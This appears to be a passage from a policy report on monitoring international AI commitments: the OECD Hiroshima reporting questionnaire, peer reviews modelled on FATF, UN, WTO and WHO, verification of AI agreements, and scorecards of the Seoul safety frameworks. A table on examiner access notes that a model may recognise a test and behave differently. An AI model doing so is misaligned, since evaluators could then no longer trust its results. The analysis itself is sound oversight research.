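In December 2025, G7 ministers asked the OECD to make the reports easier to understand, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the US advocacy group CAIDP. The OECD launched a revised questionnaire in Paris on 28 May 2026 (OECD, 2026). The questions are in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*.

| | Version 1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
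| Launch | February 2025 | May 2026 |
| Numbered questions | 39 | 31, many with follow-ups |
| Form of the answers | Mostly open text | Tick boxes and open text |
| Who answers what | The same questions for everyone | Questions marked for model developers, application developers or deployers |
| Published reports | 25 by the end of 2025 | 35 by 30 November 2026 |

A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system, such as a hospital with a diagnostic tool. Under version 2.0, for example, the OECD recommends the question about training data sources only for model developers. Organisations that build or use AI agents tick which controls they apply, such as limits on the tools an agent can use or human approval for sensitive actions. They can also tick "not currently implemented". Two items come from the New Delhi commitments on usage statistics and testing in more languages, so companies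 now at least have a place to report on those promises.

The new form is also meant to be quicker, especially for small firms. The OECD estimated that the pilot version would take three to four hours, depending on how easily an organisation could find the information. Companies that already comply with EU law can reuse some of their work. According to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, CeSIA, the group that criticised the Paris Call, found that 80% of the questions cover topics that are also in the EU's AI Act or its code of practice. Of these questions, 58%, or a little under half of the total, align strongly or partly with the EU requirements.

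### Who has filed

More than 50 organisations had pledged by the launch to report under version 2.0. The OECD encouraged them to report by 1 September 2026 if they wanted to be included in its next analysis. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* counts 31 reports submitted between June and September, so at most 31 arrived by 1 September. The OECD published all 31 on 2 October and has since moved the cut-off for the analysis to 15 January 2027. The full analysis is therefore not out yet, though the OECD has begun to publish early findings.

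About 20 of the organisations that pledged had published a report by 30 November, according to the OECD register. Amazon, Mistral AI and SoftBank had pledged but had not published a report under the new version. Anthropic was not on the list of pledges but published a report, and Google appears to have done the same. The pledge had no deadline, so organisations that have not reported can say they still intend to.

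Keeping organisations in the scheme may be harder than attracting them. At least nine of the 25 that reported in the first round had not filed again under their own names by 30 November, more than a year after their last reports. The pilot rules require a report every twelve months and allow the OECD to delist organisations that miss the deadline, but the announcement of version 2.0 only "invited" organisations to update their reports annually.

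The number of reports still grew, from 25 to 35, and 19 of the 35 organisations were new. Ten of the new organisations were French, whereas no French organisation reported in the first round. France held the G7 presidency in 2026, so recruitment by the host government, rather than the simpler form, may explain much of the increase. No company from China has reported in either round. Bogen and colleagues also found that organisations from 13 countries whose governments support HAIP, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, were not eligible to report.

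### What the new answers can show

Tick boxes make it possible to count practices. OECD's *Governing agentic AI* covers 31 organisations, 26 of which build or deploy AI agents. Twenty of these 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can access, rather than the model alone.

The most informative part of this result may be the six organisations that build or deploy agents but report no specific way of identifying the agents' risks. Ticking a box takes almost no effort, so a company with anything to report has little reason to leave it empty. A tick is weaker evidence, because it could represent a large team or a single meeting. So 20 seems to be an upper estimate of how many organisations have serious practices of this kind.

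Version 2.0 fixes some of the problems that Bogen and colleagues found, but still has almost no questions that call for numbers about safety. A company can tick "independent third-party red teaming" without reporting which models the outsiders attacked, for how long or what they found. The OECD invites organisations to estimate what their compliance work costs, but not to count their incidents. The form separates current from planned practice in only a few places. It has no question about what has changed since the last report, or about whether anyone outside the organisation has checked the answers.

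An open and flexible questionnaire attracts more organisations but makes their answers harder to compare. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the reports are for. If the aim is to spread good habits, 35 loosely comparable reports are better than five strictly comparable ones, since a small firm can learn from writing its own report and from reading Microsoft's. But five reports with the same numbers for the same period would be far more useful for holding the developers of the most powerful models to account.

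Because version 2.0 already sorts organisations by role, the OECD could keep the short form for most of them and also require a set of figures from developers of the most advanced models. Some of those developers might then leave, but their absence would at least be easy to see, whereas a vague report can hide the same lack of information.

### Reports from governments

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 24 requires each party to report to the Conference of the Parties, made up of all the states that have joined, within two years of becoming a party and periodically after that. The convention takes effect at least three months after the fifth ratification, so no first report could be due before 2027.

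Each party has to report what it has done to apply the convention to public authorities and to address risks from private companies. These reports will mainly cover outputs, such as laws and guidelines. The Conference decides the format, so it could ask for more, such as how many people challenged a decision made with AI and how many succeeded. The two-year wait for reports is also long, given how quickly developers replace their models.

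UNESCO's member states adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021. It is not a treaty, but they are supposed to report on it every four years. UNESCO also offers a readiness assessment, in which a country examines its laws, society, economy, education and technical infrastructure with UNESCO's help. The assessment describes the country's current situation and does not check whether it kept a promise. If the country later repeated the assessment with the same questions, though, the first one could provide the baseline that most AI initiatives lack. Comparing countries would be harder, because they do their assessments at different times and with different teams.

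UN human rights treaties have imposed such duties for decades. A state that joins one of the main treaties has to report regularly to a committee of independent experts. Campaign groups send the committee their own "shadow reports". The committee questions the government's delegation in public, then publishes concerns and recommendations that the government is expected to respond to in its next report.

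Many governments report late. In 2012 Navi Pillay, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, found that only 16% of the reports due to UN human rights committees in 2010 and 2011 had arrived on time. The committees already had a backlog, so they could not have reviewed every report promptly even if all had arrived on time. An AI secretariat should work out how many pages its staff can read before it decides how much information to request. Some committees now send a government a list of specific questions and treat the answers as its report, which saves work for both sides and makes it harder for the government to respond with general descriptions.

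Even so, repeated reporting seems to do some good. Earlier research associated reporting to the committees with better human rights practices, and *The Proof Is in the Process* (Creamer and Simmons, 2020) documents four processes that may explain the link: officials absorb the treaty's norms, governments learn and build capacity, campaigners and journalists use the reporting process to put pressure on governments at home, and the committees' work develops the law. The main doubt is whether reporting causes the improvement, since governments that report conscientiously may be the ones that were already willing to improve. Evidence that the four processes occur makes a real effect more plausible, but does not show how large it is.

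The HAIP framework clearly has one of these processes, because companies say they learned from preparing their reports, but it has much less of the outside pressure. A human rights committee reads a government's report, knows what critics think of it and can ask the government about both. The OECD could cheaply add some of this pressure by letting researchers, customers and campaign groups publish comments beside each company's report, and giving the company a right of reply.

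### A checklist for a usable questionnaire

Small changes to a question can make the answers much more useful. Instead of a box for "independent third-party red teaming", the OECD could ask developers of advanced models:

> For each flagship model you released in 2026, did an outside team attack it before release? If so, give the team's name, the hours it spent, how many serious flaws it found and how many you had fixed by the release date. If you only plan to do this, give the start date.

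A company might answer that outsiders spent 240 hours on its model and found five serious flaws, and that it had fixed four of them by the release date. The reviewer would then know to ask about the fifth. The company could still undercount the flaws, but the outside team could contradict such a specific statement.

Before sending out a questionnaire, its designers should check that they have done the following:

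- Matched each question to a commitment and to the kinds of organisation that it applies to.
- Fixed the period and the models or policies that the answers must cover.
- Offered separate boxes for "in use", "on trial", "planned", "not done" and "not applicable".
- Asked for at least one number about each important practice, with the total it comes from, such as 8 alerts out of 10 events.
- Asked about failures as well as successes, and what the organisation did about them.
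- Required a full answer on the form, and saved dated copies of any linked documents.
- Asked what has changed since the last report and why.
- Asked who outside the organisation has checked each answer, and when.
- Provided a confidential annex for details that would help attackers.
- Tested the questions and the scoring rules on a few trial answers.
- Made sure that the secretariat has enough staff to read the answers and ask follow-up questions.

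## Organising examination by peers and outside experts

Even with a good questionnaire, a signatory is reporting on itself, so someone else has to question the signatory and decide whether the results are good enough. Governments have examined each other this way for decades. Their reviews of money laundering, human rights, trade and health emergencies are the most useful models for AI.

### Money laundering: rating laws and results separately

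The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. It has about 40 members, and nine regional bodies apply its standards elsewhere, so it covers more than 200 countries and territories. These examine each other in "mutual evaluations". An early version of FATF's *5th Round Procedures* sets out the steps for the current round:

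1. At least seven months before the visit, the country sends information on its laws and its main risks. Other governments report how well it has cooperated with them.
2. Five or six assessors, mostly officials from other member governments, choose the areas that need most attention. The team must include experts in law, finance and law enforcement.
3. The assessors visit the country, question officials and businesses, and draft a report.
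4. Three reviewers, usually from countries that did not supply an assessor, check the draft for quality and consistency.
5. FATF's members debate the report in a plenary meeting and adopt it.

The report contains 51 ratings. Forty are for "technical compliance", meaning whether the country has the laws and powers that each of FATF's 40 Recommendations requires. The other 11 are for effectiveness, meaning whether the country achieves the results that FATF calls Immediate Outcomes.

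For each outcome, the methodology that FATF (2022) adopted for this round describes a country that achieves it, lists the questions assessors must answer ("core issues"), and suggests useful evidence. Under Immediate Outcome 7, for example, a country should investigate money laundering, prosecute offenders and punish them effectively. Suppose a country whose main risk is drug cartels reports 900 investigations a year but only 40 prosecutions, all of small-time couriers. The assessors would ask why so few cases reached court and why none involved the cartels, and would probably give a poor rating despite the 900 investigations.

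Assessors use statistics but decide the rating by judgement. The country must prove that its system works, and if it supplies no evidence, the assessors must conclude that the system doesn't work. A similar rule made the White House scores misleading, because the scorers looked only at what companies had published. The rule is fairer in a mutual evaluation, where the assessors ask for the evidence and must keep it confidential.

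FATF (2022) combined the results for the 120 jurisdictions with a published evaluation by December 2021. The percentages are averages across the Recommendations or outcomes:

| | Satisfactory technical compliance | Satisfactory effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| FATF members | 85% | 43% |
| Other jurisdictions | 73% | 14% |
| All 120 | 76% | 21% |

Timing explains part of the gap between the technical and effectiveness ratings. The technical ratings include upgrades that countries earned after their evaluations, while the effectiveness ratings come from the original reports. The definitions do not explain the gap, because the standard for effectiveness is more lenient. A country can need "moderate improvements" and still get a satisfactory rating for effectiveness, whereas satisfactory technical compliance allows only minor shortcomings.

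Upgrades raised the share of countries with satisfactory rules on assessing risk from 51% to 75%, while about 34% were effective on the matching outcome. The upgrades therefore widened the gap between rules and effectiveness from about 17 points to about 41. This is one Recommendation out of 40, and elsewhere the gap is much wider than 17 points. On identifying who really owns a company, 52% of jurisdictions had adequate laws and 9% were effective.

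FATF credits its evaluations with much of the improvement in technical compliance, which it says rose from 36% in 2012 to 76%. The Basel Institute on Governance (2025), a Swiss non-profit, puts the average rise since 2013 at only 12 percentage points. The figures probably use different baselines. Both concern laws rather than results, and Kateryna Boguslavska of the same institute (2024) doubts whether spending on these systems is "leading to tangible results". Similarly, eucrim's *MONEYVAL* reports that many jurisdictions in the Council of Europe's regional body improved their technical ratings after evaluation but still had weaknesses in prosecuting money laundering and confiscating assets.

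The prospect of a visit at least makes governments prepare. In a sample of 59 countries, nearly two-thirds had completed a risk assessment in the year before the assessors arrived, and for more than half it was their first. But the assessors then see policies too new to have had any effect.

The plenary is the main weakness. NUP (2026), a university in Cyprus, explains that delegates negotiate changes to draft reports and challenge their findings. This can correct mistakes, but it also lets a government lobby for a better rating. The evaluations have also been slow. More than eight years into the previous round, FATF and its regional bodies had published reports on only 120 of 205 jurisdictions. The current rules from FATF (2022), amended in June 2026, set a six-year cycle and give countries three years to fix the problems assessors find. FATF (2025) adopted evaluations of Belgium and Malaysia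 under the new process in October 2025.

### Human rights: recommendations from any government

The UN Human Rights Council runs the Universal Periodic Review, which covers all 193 UN member states. It reviews about 42 a year, so a state's turn comes every four and a half to five years. The review starts from three documents:

- The government's own report.
- A compilation of what UN bodies have found about the country, by the UN human rights office.
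- The same office's summary of submissions from campaign groups and other outsiders.

Any UN member can then question the government and make recommendations during a three-and-a-half-hour session in Geneva. Three states chosen by lot help prepare the record. The government "supports" the recommendations it accepts and "notes" those it declines. The next review is supposed to look at what the government did about the recommendations it accepted.

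The review produces a long list of recommendations, often more than 200, but no rating or overall verdict. Individual states make the recommendations, so some contradict each other and many ask for little action. McMahon and Ascherio (2012), in *A Step Ahead in Promoting Human Rights?*, sorted recommendations by how much action they demanded. They found that African and Asian governments tended to ask for less than Western and Latin American ones.

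Terman and Voeten (2018), in *The Relational Politics of Shame*, found that states are more lenient towards their strategic partners, but that the state under review is more likely to accept criticism from a partner than similar criticism from another state. Excluding a signatory's allies from its review would therefore reduce leniency somewhat, but it would also remove the critics the signatory is most likely to listen to.

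The best-known figure on implementation comes from UPR Info, a Geneva non-profit that follows the reviews. In 2014 it reported that 48% of recommendations had led to at least partial action about halfway to the next review. The figure relies on what governments, campaign groups and UN bodies told UPR Info, and it does not show what governments would have done anyway. It also depends on how demanding the recommendations were. Suppose one country recommends that a government "continue promoting responsible AI", and another recommends that it publish, by 2028, a register of every algorithm its police use. If the government accepts the first, notes the second and holds a conference on responsible AI, it can say that it has implemented every recommendation it accepted.

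Nearly every state has taken part, which is rare for a UN process. But the United States did not attend its scheduled review in November 2025, and the Council could not force it to.

### Trade: facts without verdicts

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) examine each other's policies through the Trade Policy Review Mechanism. The four members with the largest shares of world trade, counting the European Union as one, have a review every three years, the next 16 every five years, and most others every seven.

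The government writes a policy statement, and the WTO's secretariat writes a separate and usually much longer report. Secretariat staff send the government questions and visit its capital, but they alone are responsible for the report. Other members submit written questions and discuss both documents at a meeting. The WTO publishes the reports and the minutes.

Under the WTO's rules, the reviews are not a basis for enforcing obligations or settling disputes, and they can't impose new commitments. A government can therefore explain an awkward subsidy with less fear of losing a case because of its answer, although other countries' trade lawyers can still read the report. But no one in the review rules on whether the subsidy broke a commitment, so a government can give the same evasive answer every time, and the main consequence is that it will be asked again.

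### Health: comparing a country's scores with outsiders' scores

The International Health Regulations, a binding agreement on disease outbreaks, require governments to build the capacity to detect and respond to health emergencies. Governments score themselves every year. Since 2016 the World Health Organization (WHO) has also offered a voluntary Joint External Evaluation, which it recommends every four to five years.

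The country first scores itself from 1 to 5 on each indicator, in areas such as laboratories and disease surveillance. Specialists from other countries and international organisations then visit for about a week, look at the evidence and agree final scores with their hosts. The report also lists priority actions, which makes it useful to health ministries and donors.

Tsai and Katz (2018), in *Measuring Global Health Security*, compared countries' annual self-scores with their external evaluations. Countries generally rated themselves more highly than the visiting teams did. Optimism probably explains some of the gap, but the two exercises also used different questions and often took place in different years. The older annual questionnaire relied heavily on yes-or-no answers. A country with an emergency plan could answer yes and get full credit, while visitors who learned that nobody had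 ever tested the plan might give the country a 2.

The comparison would be fairer if the country and the visitors scored the same indicators in the same month. AI initiatives could do this cheaply by asking outsiders to re-score a sample of signatories' answers. If the outsiders' scores were consistently a point lower, readers would know roughly how far to discount the other answers. A full point would be too large a discount if the outsiders had chosen the most doubtful cases.

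The weakness of the Joint External Evaluation is that the visiting experts negotiate the scores with a government that invited them and can decline to invite them again. As with the Global Health Security Index, a score for capacity also doesn't show how well a country will cope with a real outbreak.

### How the four reviews compare

| | Money laundering (FATF) | Human rights (UN) | Trade (WTO) | Health (WHO) |
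|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Assessors come from other governments, and members approve the report | Governments speak for themselves | Secretariat writes its own report | Visitors agree scores with the country |
| Access | Visit, interviews and confidential documents | Three documents and a public session | Questionnaire, visits and written questions | Visit and the country's own evidence |
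| Cost | High: eight or nine outside experts and at least 18 months | Low for other states, but a lot of drafting for the state under review | Moderate, mostly secretariat time | Moderate: a team for about a week |
| Candour | Mixed, since a poor rating can be costly | Low on sensitive subjects | Fairly high on facts, because reviews have no legal effect | Fairly high where a country wants help |
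| Political bias | Lobbying in the plenary | Strong, in both praise and criticism | Mostly in the choice of questions | Pressure to keep the host happy |

The entries for candour and bias are judgements, as nobody has measured all four reviews on the same scale. Still, the table shows that designers face trade-offs. FATF's assessors see the most, but FATF can publicly list countries with serious weaknesses, so governments have good reason to hide problems. The trade reviews probably get franker answers because less depends on the outcome.

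Of the four models, only the UN human rights review puts submissions from campaign groups in a separate document. This is an important advantage for AI, because signatories will rarely volunteer complaints from people their systems have harmed. The other three models could easily add such a document.

### Proposals for AI

The quickest option is to use the human rights review itself. *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (Global Partners Digital, 2025) criticised a draft UN resolution on AI governance for having no clear connection to the review, and called for one. *From the AI Accountability Gap to a Global Accountability Infrastructure* (Venturini and Meira, 2026) proposed making harms from AI a permanent part of the review and of other UN human rights work. It also called for a permanent international mechanism to document these harms, because affected communities often notice them before researchers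 do.

Adding AI to the human rights reviews that states already conduct of one another would work best for examining how governments use AI. During a government's review, a campaign group could submit evidence of social scoring, of the kind the Global Index on Responsible AI collected, and other states could ask about it in public. This would require no new treaty. But AI would have to compete with torture, prisons and press freedom for a few minutes of the session. A company would not have to answer, and by the next review its models would be several generations newer.

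Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues make more ambitious proposals in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (November 2025), written for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China. Drawing on the trade reviews, they suggest continuously assessing how well each country takes part in AI governance and linking the results to countries' reputations, partly to discourage them from leaving. They also want hearings on how international bodies make major decisions about AI, with the human rights and trade reviews as precedents.

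The framework gives no procedure for either idea, and the precedents don't fit very well. The trade reviews avoid judging compliance, which is partly why governments cooperate with them. A scheme that used poor assessments to damage a country's reputation would be much closer to FATF's. The proposed hearings would be useful, but they would examine an international decision while negotiators were still working on it, which is more like a consultation than the human rights review of a state's record. The framework is more convincing as a sign that Chinese institutions and companies can support the principle of reviewing countries' commitments. Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and several Chinese universities had contributors on the project, and a researcher at Cambridge co-led it.

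Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international agency to harmonise and monitor national rules for the most advanced models. It would grow out of cooperation between government testing institutes, then monitor compliance and later try out inspections of data centres. Countries without a certified system of regulation could not import the most advanced chips. This would give importing countries a strong reason to accept a review, but the United States would have much less reason to, because its companies design most of those chips.

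### Who the peers would be

Peer review of banks works because many countries have banks, supervisors and prosecutors. An official who has inspected banks in Portugal can tell whether Peru's inspectors are doing their job. But very few officials have supervised a company that trains a leading AI model. Belfield argues that regulation of the most advanced AI can focus on five to ten companies. Most of the computing power is in the United States and China.

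Strictly speaking, then, each of these two governments has only the other as a peer, and a leading company has only its rivals. Neither government is likely to let the other's officials into its companies' offices. Rival engineers would understand what they saw, but they would also learn trade secrets, and companies that discuss each other's plans may break competition law. Nuclear plant operators send engineers to examine each other's plants and keep the reports confidential, but plants in different countries seldom compete for the same customers, as AI developers constantly do.

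A better solution is to review how governments oversee AI companies. FATF's assessors interview banks mainly to find out whether the country's supervisors make them follow the rules. An AI review could likewise interview developers to find out how well the regulator oversees them. Far more people are qualified to do this. Someone who has run an aviation or medicines regulator can recognise a working inspectorate, even if they need help with the technical details.

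The team could include two officials from other countries' regulators or testing institutes, a security specialist, and two technical researchers with no recent income from a developer. The secretariat should write the report, as in the trade reviews, and signatories should be able to publish objections but not change the ratings. Reviews could also be more frequent for countries with more computing power, so the United States and China would be reviewed most often.

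Such a team could borrow FATF's method for judging outcomes. For the incident-alert promise, the outcome might be that developers learn of serious failures elsewhere in time to avoid repeating them. The core issues could be:

- How often do developers find serious incidents before outsiders do?
- How quickly does the government pass on the alerts it receives?
- What have other developers changed because of them?
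- Has the same kind of failure happened again after an alert?

Suppose a country requires alerts within 72 hours and its companies always comply, but the alerts then sit in an official's inbox for a month. The country would get a high rating for its rules and a low one for effectiveness, and the team could explain exactly what to fix.

A favourable review of a regulator, however, isn't evidence that any particular model is safe. The peers may also have political reasons to be gentle. Many governments depend on American or Chinese companies for chips, models or cloud services, and a harsh report could put that access at risk. Choosing reviewers by lot from a trained pool would help a little, because the country under review could not choose friendly reviewers.

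Staffing peer reviews would be a burden for a small initiative. If the nine governments on the Dutch list for the Paris Call reviewed each other with FATF-sized teams, they would need to fill about 80 expert places per round, or roughly nine each. Most would struggle to spare that many people who understand AI. They could use smaller teams, or review three governments a year and keep some of the same experts throughout.

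### What examiners could see

Examiners can judge only what they have access to, and most existing AI initiatives would give them little beyond published documents. Each further level of access would answer different questions:

| Access | What examiners could check | What could still mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Whether promised policies and reports exist | The documents may omit the worst results |
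| Interviews with staff and regulators | Whether people follow the written procedures | Managers may choose or coach the staff |
| Internal logs and test results | Whether alerts were timely and reports complete | Staff may not have recorded an event |
| Supervised use of a model | Whether a test gives the reported result | The model may differ from the released one, or recognise the test |
| Model weights, code and data-centre records | Whether the company tested the model it released | A determined cheat could falsify the records |

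Interviews and logs are probably the most worthwhile sources of evidence. Examiners could read the logs at the company's offices and publish only their conclusions, which would limit the risk of leaks. Direct access to model weights would let examiners answer more questions, but each additional person with access increases the risk of theft, and examiners don't need the weights to check whether a company sends its alerts on time.

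Reviewers need to speak to staff without a manager present. FATF's procedures already require the host country to prevent anyone from recording the assessors' meetings with authorities. An AI review should also protect employees who contradict their employer, because the people most likely to know about a missing log entry also have the most to lose by mentioning it.

### When a review needs verification

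A review can rely on documents and interviews when a false answer would do limited damage or when an outsider could expose it. A promise to open a whistleblower channel can be reviewed this way, because an employee can test it by trying to use the channel. A review needs technical verification when a signatory would gain a lot from cheating, the cheating would put other signatories in serious danger, and nobody could otherwise detect it. An agreement not to train models above a certain size would meet all three conditions, because if one government secretly broke it, the others could fall behind without knowing.

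*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how governments could verify an AI agreement if a well-resourced state were trying to cheat. Inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately, if governments let them in. Confirming that nobody is using those chips for a forbidden training run is much harder, partly because a developer could spread the work over many smaller sites.

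Checking that a company tested the same model it released is also difficult. Secure areas on a chip could let evaluators run an agreed test on the right model without seeing its weights, but Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a state. Most of the methods they describe still needed years of research when they wrote in November 2024. In the meantime, they expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective, and physical access can often substitute for missing technology.

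## Scoring commitments from outside the process

Peer reviews and expert visits happen only if signatories agree to them, and the signatories of most AI initiatives have not. Independent trackers, which are groups with no mandate from the signatories, can still score what governments and companies publish. Wang and colleagues did this once for the White House commitments, and the Global Index on Responsible AI does it for national policies.

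A tracker chooses which promises to follow, decides what counts as keeping each one, looks for evidence and publishes the scores. It needs nobody's permission, so it can be blunt. But it can't demand documents, and the signatories never agreed to its standard. Two competent trackers can therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same promise, as happened with the safety frameworks that AI companies promised in Seoul.

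### The Toronto scale

The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has monitored summit promises since 1996, and the university's G20 Research Group began applying the same method to the G20 in 2009. Wu and Kaur (2025) describe the method in *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report*. Researchers count the promises in the leaders' declaration, then select a few to score. For Rio, they counted 174 and selected 13. They look first for promises that are relevant to the summit and reflect the breadth of its agenda, then for ones that are measurable and that a government could at least partly keep within a year.

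Using public documents and news reports, they give each member a score for each promise:

- +1 for full compliance
- 0 for partial compliance or work in progress
- −1 for failing to comply or acting against the promise

They convert an average score S into a percentage P with the formula

P = 50 × (S + 1)

so a mean of +0.5 becomes 50 × 1.5 = 75%. With 20 members, that could mean that ten complied fully and ten partly. It could also mean that fifteen complied fully and five did nothing.

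Readers can easily mistake these percentages for the share of promises kept. The United States had the lowest score for Rio, at −0.46 or 27%, but it fully kept two of the 13 promises (15%), partly kept three and failed on eight. A government that makes only partial progress on everything gets 50%. The percentages also don't distinguish between ignoring a promise and working against it, since both get 0%. Reporting how many members received each score would solve only the first problem.

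### Full marks for everyone

At the 2023 New Delhi summit, G20 leaders promised to "promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI". *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) gave all 20 members a score of +1 on this commitment, for an average of 100%.

To earn full marks, a member had to act both to promote cooperation and to further discussions on governance. The rule set no minimum for either. Actions did not have to be new, and a verbal affirmation could count towards the cooperation requirement. The scorers also treated work on international governance as a form of cooperation, so a single action could meet both requirements.

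The evidence for Argentina includes a seminar on web accessibility and AI, a regional conference, membership of a group of countries that support the Hiroshima AI Process, and a UN General Assembly resolution on AI from March 2024. The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, so every G20 country could have cited it. A government would have had to stay out of almost all international activity on AI for a year to score −1.

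The 100% compliance score is probably correct, because the leaders had promised very little. But it doesn't measure whether AI governance improved, and it doesn't distinguish a government that negotiated a treaty from one that sent an official to a seminar. The scorers could have set a baseline by applying the same rule to the year before the summit, without holding members to a higher standard than they had agreed to. If 18 of the 20 members would already have earned full marks, readers would know that most members had to do almost nothing new to keep the promise.

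The next summit, in Rio, received no AI score because none of the 13 promises that the Toronto researchers selected was about AI. The summit's declaration did cover AI, including fairness, safety and guidelines for its use at work, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted G20 Rio de Janeiro Leaders' Declaration*. A drawback of choosing a new sample each time is that nobody can follow the same subject from one summit to the next.

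The closest of the 13 commitments was a promise to work with digital platforms on transparency and responsibility, which scored 79%. Thirteen members complied fully, seven partly, and Mexico not at all. Its scoring rule was stricter, since full compliance required "strong action" in meetings with both platforms and other stakeholders. But Wu and Kaur still judged governments by what they did in meetings, not by whether any platform disclosed more afterwards. The rule is also ambiguous, because a government that pushed platforms hard but met nobody else fits the definition of partial compliance (0) and arguably also that of non-compliance (−1), as it has not taken strong action with both.

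### What became of the Seoul promises

The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments gave trackers more to check. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. Each framework had to explain how the company would assess severe risks, the threshold at which a risk would become intolerable, and what the company would do if a model crossed that threshold. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the threshold.

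No official body checked the results, so the Midas Project (2025), a US non-profit watchdog, published its Seoul Commitment Tracker that February. It found that ten of the sixteen companies, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had failed to fulfil every component of the promise in public. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B−, and six companies got an F. Even the better frameworks, such as those of OpenAI and Microsoft, had vague thresholds that did not cover all the risks.

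Four more companies had signed by December 2025. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, list the same twelve published frameworks as METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and name six signatories that had published nothing. That leaves two of the twenty signatories on neither list:

| Position in December 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
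| Framework published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI |
| Nothing published | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |
| On neither list | IBM, Samsung Electronics |

This appears to be the latest full count. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a framework, so their frameworks are no longer just voluntary promises. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

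The best evidence on companies' conduct in 2026 is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic came first with only a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. The grades cover much more than the Seoul promises, which DeepSeek never signed. The institute also campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, so it may not be a neutral judge.

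One of its findings bears directly on the Seoul commitments. According to Axios, the index's reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems reached specified danger thresholds. METR had found conditions for halting development in all four companies' frameworks. Anyone who recorded that these companies had published frameworks, but did not check them again, would have missed the change.

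Companies can also weaken a framework before it is final. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the company removed them from the final version in August 2025. Stelling and colleagues point out that Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of its hacking skills.

### Two verdicts on the same frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, assessed the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company defines the maximum risk it will accept, such as a number of deaths. They scored each company on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard), then weighted the scores by importance and averaged them. Firm promises scored higher than phrases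 like "may consider".

The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI was close behind Anthropic with 33%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion. Suppose one company scores 75% on staff reporting and 10% on audits, while another scores 10% and 50%. With equal weights they average 42.5% and 30%, but a company that copied the better practice in each case would score 62.5%. For the real frameworks, this "peer ceiling" was 54%, three times the median:

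| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks, for example with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Governance has the highest ceiling, perhaps because companies can copy committees and audits from older industries. But few have done so, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Risk analysis has the lowest ceiling, which suggests nobody has a good method yet. No company scored above 10% on having a process to find kinds of risk it hadn't already listed.

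So Cohere kept its promise to publish a framework, yet scored 8% for what the framework contains. The two verdicts are compatible, because they answer different questions. METR's comparison of what each framework includes makes it possible to ask a third question in between, about some of the contents that companies promised:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Did the signatory publish a framework? | Yes for 12 of 20 |
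| Does the framework contain capability thresholds and conditions for halting both deployment and development? | Yes for 6 of 20 |
| Does the framework meet standards like those of older high-risk industries? | No company scored above 34% |

The six in the second row are Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Midas Project also found that six companies had fulfilled the promise, but they can't have been the same six, because it put Meta among the failures.

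The companies would look good in a headline based on the first row and very bad in one based on the third. The second row is the fairest test of whether they kept their commitments, since the Seoul text called for thresholds and a willingness to stop. The third row is more useful to a government deciding whether voluntary frameworks are enough.

Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and they call their criteria aspirational. Aviation and nuclear power developed their practices over decades, partly by learning from accidents. The field's youth matters most for risk analysis, where the methods may not exist yet, and is a weaker excuse for missing audits, which other industries already know how to do.

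The peer ceiling shows that at least one company considered each practice feasible enough to commit to in writing. It does not show that one company could adopt them all at once, or that doing so would make its models safer. The scores measure whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is any good or whether the company keeps it. A company could earn credit for a threshold set so high that no model would ever reach it.

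The Seoul signatories could have avoided some of this argument by agreeing on a standard beforehand. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), published five months before the deadline, proposes seven criteria, each graded from A to F, and 21 indicators. The governments and companies could have adopted this rubric or written their own.

### A tracker with ties to the companies

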